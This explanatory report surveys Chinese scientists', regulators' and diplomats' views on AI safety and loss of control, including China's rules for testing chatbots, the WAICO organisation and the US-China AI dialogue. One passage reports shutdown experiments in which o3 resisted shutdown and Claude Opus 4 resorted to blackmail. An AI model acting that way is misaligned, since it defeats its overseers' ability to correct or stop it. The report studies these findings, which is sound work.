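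Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yao, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and the British scientist Stuart Russell. Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements at these meetings. The statement from the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, is the best recent guide to Zhang's position. AIR published it in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

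The London participants put misuse first. They argue that AI lets less skilled people cause harm and increases the harm that anyone can cause. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. Their statement lists loss of control near the end, among the wider risks ahead. This order reflects urgency more than severity, so it doesn't contradict Xue. It also doesn't show how Zhang would rank the dangers himself, since a joint statement contains what all its signatories can accept. Yao also took part, although his best-known warning concerns deception.

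### Different causes, different remedies

Part of the disagreement comes from the term 失控, "loss of control". A glossary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, *人工智能风险相关术语研究(二)* (2025), notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of it. In ordinary use it can mean that a machine no longer works as its rules or users require, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. A chatbot that invents facts is out of control only in the first sense, because its owner can still switch it off.

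Zhang Bo (张钹), who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has often used the term in the first sense. In a 2022 speech quoted by Logogram, he said that experts had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while they were still rudimentary. He blames the technology itself, because today's systems learn patterns from data, which makes them hard to explain and unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Older "expert systems", which followed rules written by people, were rigid and limited. Zhang wants a "third generation" of AI that combines knowledge with data to overcome both sets of faults.

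He also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience that better engineering may not remove, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. He has said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should face restrictions. He recommends law and public scrutiny to address misuse. For accidents, he recommends thorough testing, supervision from research through to use, and plans for repairing the damage. In 2022 he dismissed the idea that people might misuse AI to create weapons, a judgement that the London participants would now reject. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of AI.

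Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, emphasises the speed and breadth of machine learning. He has consistently expected human-level general AI in about 2045. In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues traced its dangers to models that people can't interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to a "consciousness" that people can't control. Logogram finds the last idea confused, because "consciousness" seems to mean an ability to learn efficiently in one part of the paper and a tendency to escape control in another. Huang also distinguishes sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, like pollution from fertiliser. He counts the flood of poor AI-generated text among the slow ones.

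The remedies he proposes have changed. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the American Future of Life Institute that asked developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he called for speeding up safety work without slowing AI, which he described as building stronger shields instead of blunting the spear, but he never withdrew his support for the pause. He has also called for spending as much on risk as on development, although he doubts that this will happen. Logogram observes that his own academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

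Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sees the main problem as an imbalance between the two kinds of work. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. This is a principle more than a measurement, because there is no common unit for the two. He and his colleagues also proposed a "Causal Ladder" with three layers of protection:

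1. Approximate alignment uses basic training methods, such as showing a model examples of good answers.
2. Intervention lets people examine the system and correct it more precisely.
3. Reflection has the system check its own actions against human values and improve its understanding of them.

Logogram finds that the ladder points to useful areas of research but isn't a plan. It includes techniques that researchers haven't yet perfected, and nobody knows whether they would work on a system as capable as a human. Zhou now wants developers to "make safe AI" from the start instead of making finished AI safe, but his laboratory's main example, a model called SafeWork-R1, uses methods close to those of ordinary advanced models. Zhou has a stronger claim than Huang to practising what he recommends, since the Shanghai laboratory is one of China's most active safety research organisations and produces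 much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

The main dispute over remedies is whether protection can keep pace with AI. If it can, Huang's stronger shields and Zhou's balanced progress are reasonable, and a pause would delay benefits for little gain. Zeng, who also signed the call for a pause, thinks nobody yet knows how to protect people from a superintelligence. The *Science* article contains another difficulty for Huang's argument. Defences against capable AI will have to use capable AI, which may have the same faults, so researchers must first learn to make those systems safe.

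### What the scientists asked of governments

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi signed it, according to MIRI. MIRI's memo names no other Chinese signatories, but it is a selection of encouraging quotations, not a full list. The Carnegie Endowment writes of "high-level figures from China's AI community" taking part in international forums and publications such as this statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This suggests that other Chinese researchers may have signed, but Carnegie doesn't identify them. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue co-authored the *Science* article a year later, but that doesn't prove they signed the 2023 statement.

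According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese participation in these efforts helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern, though secondary to economic growth. The statement compares the risk to pandemics to convey how serious it is. It does not recommend that governments treat AI as they treated COVID-19, and signing it is not evidence that a researcher supports lockdowns, health codes or other pandemic measures.

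Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that simple analogies between AI and nuclear technology are misleading because they hide differences in how the technologies work and cause harm, and encourage people to see the world as a new Cold War in which only two powers count. Su and Jia also want international cooperation on AI safety, but under arrangements that suit AI. Their objection is about which institutions to use and doesn't address how large the danger is.

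The *Science* article contains much more detailed requests. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and their co-authors estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of publications on AI concern safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to:

- create expert, well-funded institutions that can act quickly and concentrate on the few most powerful systems
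- require incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and registration of important information about frontier models, and monitor the use of supercomputers
- give outside auditors deep access to a model from the start of its development
- make developers prove that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, through a "safety case" of the kind used in aviation
- hold developers liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented
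- set rules in advance that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and loosen if progress slows.

The automatic rules are meant to work despite disagreement about when dangerous AI will arrive. The strict rules apply only when a dangerous capability appears, so a government needn't decide whether that will happen in three years or thirty. This approach depends on good tests, and the co-authors admit that present tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. They therefore ask for wide safety margins and put the burden of proof on the developer.

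Tsinghua's Chinese translation leaves out an important part of the English version, the call for mandatory whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which would help the government learn of problems early. It also says only that regulators can require access for auditors, while the English says they "can and should". The translator shortened other passages too, so these changes may reflect haste rather than policy.

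The third International Dialogue produced the Venice statement in September 2024, with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Bengio among the signatories. According to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on safety governance in industry by the state think tank CAICT, the signatories asked countries to act together against catastrophic risks from AI. CAICT classes the meeting as "track-two" dialogue, meaning talks between people who don't represent their governments. At the next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao and others called for red lines on AI behaviour.

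The London statement of 2026 makes more specific requests. Its signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They think voluntary promises are not enough, so they propose a "legal compact" to make these obligations binding. For biology, they want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and graded oversight of AI, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a historical warning and do not appeal to China's handling of COVID-19.

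A few Chinese legal scholars have taken up such warnings. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Zhou Hui (周辉) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that the State Council should have legal power to temporarily suspend specific high-risk AI technologies, citing AI scientists' fears about superintelligence. He wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse.

### The case for giving loss of control a lower priority

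In a 58-page report of November 2025, CAICT accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, could become self-aware and escape control. But it gave this risk only medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT compares risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

CAICT gives the highest priority to risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because the harm is relatively small but likely and the technology is widely used. AGI escaping control would be extremely severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. The lowest-priority group includes uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage.

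There is a good case for this order. Regulators have limited staff, and existing AI systems already harm people. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT had recently tested 15 coding models and rated two of them high-risk. A company can fix a leaking chatbot this year. Rules written now for a future AGI may address the wrong design, because nobody knows what kind of system it will be. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, despite giving it a lower priority, and could raise its rank as evidence appears.

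The result depends heavily on how the variables combine. The summary gives no formula, so the following calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers. Severity runs from 1 to 10, and likelihood and maturity run from 0 to 1. The first score multiplies the three values. The second squares severity before multiplying, which gives it more weight.

| Invented example | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Simple score | Score with severity squared |
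|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals with existing AI | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Data leak from a chatbot | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| General AI escapes human control | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Loss of control comes last under the simple score, at less than a third of the score for a data leak. When severity counts for more, loss of control moves ahead of the data leak into second place. Both columns use the same facts about the three risks and differ only in the judgement of how much severity should matter.

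The severity scale matters as much as the weight. On a scale that stops at 10, the loss of human control over AI counts as less than twice as bad as an attack on hospitals. Severity could instead be the number of people seriously harmed, with 1,000 for the hospital attack and one billion for loss of control (again, invented figures). Loss of control would then rank first by a huge margin under the simple score, even if its likelihood fell from one in ten to one in ten thousand.

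CAICT's defenders can use the same example to argue that if a harm is large enough, almost any guess about its likelihood will rank it first, so a regulator would be setting priorities by a number that nobody can check. This is a serious objection to ranking risks only by multiplying likelihood by harm, but it also weakens CAICT's own ranking, which relies on a judgement that loss of control is unlikely soon. CAICT admits in its 2026 report that it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biochemical weapons. Governments face the same difficulty with rare pandemics, although CAICT doesn't make that comparison.

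The immaturity of a technology is a doubtful reason to give its risks low priority. Ranking risks by technological maturity helps identify those that need action today, but it can delay work that takes years. Yao and his co-authors argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm. A company can compensate people for a data leak and improve its security, but people who permanently lost control of AI would have no chance to correct their mistakes.

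Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November report and called this surprising, since CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance. A terrorist could use AI to help make a pathogen without any AI escaping control, so low confidence in AGI is no reason to delay work on biological misuse.

CAICT's estimate of likelihood may change as well. Its 2026 report describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 84 percent of trials where it faced shutdown. These artificial tests show that part of the problem exists before AGI, though they don't show that either model could escape into the world. The report ends by warning that AI may one day exceed human intelligence and that nobody can be sure it would then act in humanity's interests.

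CAICT's ordering of risks is sensible for assigning inspectors this year, but it is a poor guide to how much a country should spend on preventing an irreversible disaster.

### Personal views and institutional authority

Most of the warnings above, including Yao's remark on deception, Zeng's statements on extinction and Zhang Bo's speeches, express personal views, not ministry positions. Some of the speakers do have official standing. The Chinese government nominated Zeng as an expert adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment led by Bengio. Yao, Zeng and Xue are also among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. These roles show that the government accepts them as representatives of Chinese expertise, but not that it shares all their opinions.

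Xue's fear of uncontrolled self-improvement is evidently acceptable in public debate, since he voiced it in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. But in the same interview he praises Xi's foresight and China's leadership in AI governance at length. Logogram suggests judging such material by whether the leadership has settled the issue. Chinese experts rarely contradict settled Party policy in public, but where the leadership has not decided, the subjects they choose give some indication of what they think. Logogram also notes that many of the speeches by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were in Chinese, for audiences in China. This makes it unlikely that they were mainly trying to impress foreigners, although some experts may want to appear farsighted.

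Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, with contributions from about 40 experts, including two from CAICT. It proposes shared early warning and international emergency procedures that could halt a dangerous model, with the United Nations at the centre. The proposals may influence the thinking of the CAC, which organises the conference. But Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI, and concludes that experts, not top leaders, are driving this discussion.

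CAICT's ranking carries more institutional weight than a scientist's speech because the academy helps to set standards for the industry ministry and tests companies' models. Four people affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote its 2026 report, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Neither CAICT report binds companies or the government. Officials can cite the November ranking as a reason to postpone work on loss of control, or cite Xi's call in July 2026 to keep refining measures against it as a reason to hurry. Xi's call carries far more authority than the ranking, but it doesn't compare the urgency of this risk with that of others.

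MIRI's memo needs particular care because MIRI does advocacy as well as research and was looking for encouraging signs. The quotations are useful evidence that particular people gave these warnings, but they don't show how common such views are among Chinese scientists, and the memo omits CAICT's lower ranking of the risk. It also claims that Yao, Zeng and Xue have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but its only quotation from Xue is a complaint that international agreements are fragmented. The *Science* article Xue co-wrote is better evidence of his concern, since it names extinction as a possible outcome.

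## The institutions Chinese officials and scholars favour

Many of the scientists' proposals, such as limits that tighten automatically when AI gains dangerous abilities, have no institution to carry them out yet. China's existing institutions grew out of its controls on websites and apps. They supervise products that companies offer to the public and rely on each company to test its own first.

### One chatbot, from training to release

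The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Hangzhou company building a chatbot to answer health questions, for example, would not have to assess or file it under the Measures while using it only internally, however capable the model.

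Article 7 requires the company to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to make the data more accurate and diverse. TC260 set numerical thresholds for such duties in a technical document of February 2024, which was later developed into the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It told developers to sample a source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 percent of the material was illegal or harmful. After collection, staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable.

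Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before releasing a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, almost any public chatbot qualifies. The company sends the provincial office of the CAC its test results, blocked keywords, rules for data labellers, and terms of service. The provincial office checks the material and tries out the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision. A company that only builds on another firm's approved model goes through a simpler registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing.

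The security assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, whose 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets |
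| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damage to health, reputation or privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of a particular service | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

The Hangzhou company has to take the last group seriously because a wrong answer about a drug dose could injure someone, but most of its test questions will cover other risks. The 2024 document set a minimum of 2,000 questions for the test bank, including at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the rest. The minimums for individual risks total 1,130, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870.

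Testers then ask the chatbot at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. Another bank contains at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. A third bank of at least 500 questions covers topics it should discuss, including China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked. Without this test, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

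Pass rates of this kind suit harms that are common and individually small. A chatbot that gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 can still pass, which may be tolerable if those answers are rude or slightly inaccurate, but not if one of them is a working method for spreading a pathogen. For that danger, testers need to know whether determined experts can get the answer out of the model even once, and an average over ordinary questions can't show this.

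After release, the company must label generated images and video, protect the records of users' conversations, handle complaints and take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. If the chatbot produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the company to stop the output, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the content to the authorities. If someone uses the chatbot for something illegal, the company must warn them or restrict or end their service, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Officials can inspect the company and ask where its training data came from and how the algorithm works. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation.

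The Cybersecurity Law amendment of October 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, adds a layer above all this but changes little for the Hangzhou company. The new Article 20 commits the state to support basic research on AI and key technologies such as algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Its second paragraph supports using AI to protect networks, so the article treats AI as both a subject and a tool of governance. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026) accurately describes the amendment as formally bringing AI into the national legal framework for cybersecurity. The amendment gives ministries a statutory basis to cite when they write stricter rules.

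### Why Xue Lan wants quick and partial rules

China has thus regulated AI piece by piece, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Xue, the Tsinghua policy scholar who fears uncontrolled self-improvement, is also the best-known defender of this method. He calls it agile governance, by which he means regulating a fast-changing technology through quick, partial and revisable rules made in cooperation with companies.

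Xue explained the idea to a podcast host, Kuo, in *Agile Governance* in the summer of 2026. A careful regulator normally studies the whole problem, reviews the evidence and tries to draft a rule without gaps. The regulator then consults experts and the people affected, and adopts the rule after due process. Xue, who has spent his career in public policy, accepts this procedure in general, but he argues that frontier models now change within months or even weeks, so they have already changed by the time the rule is adopted. He also considers AI harder to regulate than biotechnology because it affects nearly every sector, while biotechnology matters only in some. In his view, a regulator who wants to be useful therefore has to give up trying to be comprehensive and accurate about everything.

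The history of generative AI supports him on timing. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text the Commission had designed around particular uses. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final text three months later. The Chinese rules covered chatbots quickly because they are much narrower and left most other questions for later.

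Xue's other main point, as he told Kuo, is that regulators should stop treating companies as enemies in a game of cat and mouse. A practical argument for this is that a company's engineers usually see a new ability or fault before any official does, and they have little reason to mention it if the first response is a fine. Officials who talk regularly with engineers can also learn which requirements are impossible to meet, such as the truth-and-accuracy rule that the CAC softened in 2023. Three outside analysts, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that economic worries after the COVID-19 lockdowns also favoured the softer wording.

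The crackdown on technology companies is the hardest case for agile governance. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Kuo asked Xue whether the episode was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". In the interview Xue places it in the same line of regulatory development as the 2017 AI plan and the generative AI rules.

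The continuity is real in one respect, because officials had tolerated the platforms' growth for years and then changed course when they judged the risks too large. But Xue's definition involves more than speed, and the crackdown was neither light nor cooperative. Several companies learned of a decision only when it was already in effect. A better defence of his theory would be that the crackdown shows what happens when regulators don't follow it. If they had made small corrections to lending and competition from about 2015, they might not have needed such large ones in 2021. This defence is reasonable, but it means accepting that China did not practise agile governance towards its most important technology companies in the years before the crackdown.

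### Uncertain companies and friendly regulators

Revisable rules burden companies. A developer may spend six months and a large sum training a model, and a rule change in the fifth month can waste the work. Large companies cope better because they have compliance departments and know the officials. A small company may avoid any product that a regulator might later dislike. Kuo calls this part of the Chinese approach "regulatory uncertainty by design".

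Xue's supporters can answer that a comprehensive law also creates uncertainty, because nobody knows for years how courts and officials will apply it, and legislators are slow to fix mistakes. In China, TC260's standards also remove some of the doubt. The Hangzhou company knows roughly how many questions it must ask and how many answers must be acceptable. Frequent revision is a fairly small burden if the regulator publishes every change and allows time to adapt. The burden is much greater if a company has to guess what the rules are, as when officials delay the text of a new standard.

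A more serious danger is that partnership will weaken oversight. Companies help write the standards that officials later apply to them, and they carry out or pay for their own security assessments. An official who depends on a company for information may hesitate to suspend its main product, especially when the leadership wants Chinese AI to catch up with American AI. The public would have trouble noticing, because China has no independent newspapers or opposition parties that could investigate a friendly relationship between a ministry and a developer.

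In his 2026 speech, Xue compares today's AI models to the engines of early cars, which became useful to society only with roads, driving licences, traffic laws and insurance. He thinks AI needs similar support, including audits, certification, regulatory sandboxes and liability rules, which should turn values such as fairness and transparency into measurable, enforceable technical requirements. As an example, he notes that reports suggested years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than physicians, but hospitals still need to know who is responsible when a patient dies.

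These tools would help if the auditor were independent of both the developer and the officials who promote the industry. Such independence is difficult in China, where state research institutes evaluate models, advise ministries and support the industry. Liability is stronger in one way, because a company that must pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it even if the regulator is friendly.

Relying on partial and revisable rules also means assuming that people will survive the first mistake and learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, but not for a permanent loss of control over AI. Xue seems to accept this difference, since he co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article that calls for much stricter treatment of frontier models. The two positions are compatible if agile governance covers ordinary uses of AI and stricter rules apply to a small number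 of frontier systems, but China's binding measures do not yet make that distinction.

### A network in place of a safety institute

An institute that tests the most dangerous models could be one way to draw it. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and about ten jurisdictions had one by February 2025. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, first appeared publicly that month at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua was one of the event's two hosts.

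The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development before safety, reversing the order in the English name. "Network" is also a more accurate description, because the association joins universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry, and each keeps its own staff and work. Besides its work abroad, the association advises the Chinese government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, although CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all do so separately.

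Singer and colleagues name Fu Ying (傅莹), along with Yao, Xue and Zeng, as important in building the association. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua. The association's website does not list her, but she wrote an opinion article about the launch. In mid-2025 the association had no formal secretariat, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its leaders say that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues believe them but could not establish the exact relationship.

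The network structure let the government admit the main candidates for a national AI safety institute to one association, which avoided a politically difficult choice among them. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists had welcomed the idea of a national institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began to compete for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng led several of the efforts, including a body for the city of Beijing that appears to test models. The association also included the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination, or may be there to represent development interests.

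A statutory safety institute, created and given powers by law, could do more than the association if a developer had nearly finished a model that might help people make a pathogen. It could demand access, run its own tests and recommend a delay to a minister who could order one. The association can bring experts together and pass on a warning. Its members can test the model if the developer agrees or if the model is already open for download, but they cannot use the association's authority to make the developer cooperate.

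Few countries have gone much further than China. Parliament gave the British institute no statutory powers when it was founded, so it relied on agreements with companies. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows the Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and impose fines. Compared with the British institute, the Chinese network mainly lacks a large staff of its own, a testing budget and a single body accountable for the result. Canada, France and India also chose networks. The Chinese association is unusual among the newer bodies in its concern with catastrophic risk, which France and India left out of their announcements.

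The network had the advantage of being quick to set up, and it gives scientists who worry about catastrophe a recognised position to speak from. The network also shows that Beijing will discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, though it usually prefers to do so there. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

### The United Nations as the main forum

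Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 remains the basic statement of what China wants internationally. China submitted the text again in November 2025, to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). The initiative describes AI's risks as hard to foresee and AI governance as a matter for all humanity. It calls on countries to reach consensus through dialogue and build "open, fair and effective" mechanisms. It also supports discussions within the UN on an international body for AI, and holds that all countries, regardless of size or political system, have an equal right to develop AI.

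Chinese officials have a fair argument for the UN. Only a few countries have companies that can build frontier models, but a model released in one of them reaches people everywhere. In a club of AI powers, Kenya or Bangladesh would have no vote on rules that affect them. Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, developed this theme by saying that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, on a path that suits its own conditions. He also asked for respect for all countries' "digital sovereignty".

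The UN also suits China's interests. Developing countries form a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them have close economic ties with Beijing. UN agreements normally bind only the states that accept them, and the principle of digital sovereignty protects China's political controls on AI from foreign criticism. A treaty among a few countries with advanced AI might be faster and might include inspections, which would do more to prevent loss of control over AI but would also be more intrusive for China.

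In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to inform governments. Neither can order a developer to stop. China supports the UN process but has also built an organisation of its own.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and its founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Ethiopia.

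RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's aims as wider international cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. At the World AI Conference the next day, Xi said China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, open cooperation centres with regional organisations, and help 30 countries adopt MAZU, a Chinese system for weather warnings.

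Xi called the new body an answer to the Global South and a milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, described WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls it a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions are correct, since WAICO has the Secretary-General's goodwill and follows the Charter but is not a UN agency. China can influence it more easily than it can influence the General Assembly.

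Membership has since grown, reaching 38 founding members by November. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement on 31 July. China became the first founding member to approve it when the Standing Committee of its legislature did so on 6 November. A few days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

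Russia followed with a government decree that took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect the same day, though the date may apply only to the decree. Iranian officials have already spoken in Beijing at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. They proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to models and computing power. They also condemned unilateral sanctions and American and Israeli military uses of AI.

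China has also tried to attract richer members. In October, Brussels journalists citing unnamed sources reported that Beijing had invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az. *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, published by UA.News, reports that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, invited the United States in a November article for *People's Daily*. The United States is unlikely to join because it leads Pax Silica, a rival group that aims to keep the supply chains for chips and AI in trusted hands. The European Union has joined Pax Silica too.

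### Help for poorer countries, and influence over them

Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese power. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* warns the West against dismissing it as theatre merely because no G7 or EU member signed. On this view, an organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* think China wants to make rules as well as supply models. It can offer developing countries cheap, open models and a political coalition, while the United States still leads in chips, cloud services and the most advanced systems.

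China's influence could grow without any order from Beijing. An official from a country with no AI law might attend a course in Shanghai, learn about the CAC's system for filing and testing models, and draft similar rules at home. Her ministry might then adopt a free Chinese model, and local companies might build on it, so that their engineers come to know Chinese tools best. A few years later the country could still change suppliers, but it would have to rewrite software and retrain staff. It might also be reluctant to vote against China because China trained its regulators.

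Ukraine's foreign intelligence service makes a similar argument in the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, claiming that Beijing is using access to Chinese AI to gain long-term influence without direct political pressure. It adds that membership will make Russia more dependent on Chinese technology. Ukraine is at war with Russia, one of the founders, and has an interest in presenting the organisation as a threat, so its argument is worth considering but isn't independent evidence.

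Chinese officials present the same activities as development aid. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) quotes Guo on China's "sincere will" to build the organisation and its plans to strengthen the technological capacity of the Global South. Many governments do need this help, because they have neither the money for American systems nor the experts to judge them, and American export controls have made some of them wonder whether they can rely on American suppliers. A country may even be more independent running a free model on its own computers than paying for a service abroad.

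The two accounts are compatible. American companies and aid programmes also create dependence while providing something useful, and the governments that joined WAICO know that China expects to benefit. Brazil and Indonesia are large enough to take Chinese training and still buy from other suppliers, but smaller members will find that harder.

For catastrophic risk, the more important weakness is that WAICO's announced work is mainly training, access and cooperation. These could help indirectly, since a country with trained staff is better able to notice a dangerous incident. But few members build frontier models, and China is by far the strongest member in AI. Publishing a critical assessment of a Chinese model would be good evidence of WAICO's independence.

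### The dialogue with the United States

Any agreement that restrains the most capable models needs the United States to take part. The Chinese and US governments held an earlier official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no agreement. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

AI returned to the agenda in September 2026, when Chinese and US negotiators discussed it during economic consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Days later, Xi met President Donald Trump at the White House, and they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue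 amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he describes the purpose as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, the victims might take it for a deliberate attack. The first country could use the incident channel to explain quickly that a test had gone wrong and provide supporting technical details, which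 could prevent retaliation.

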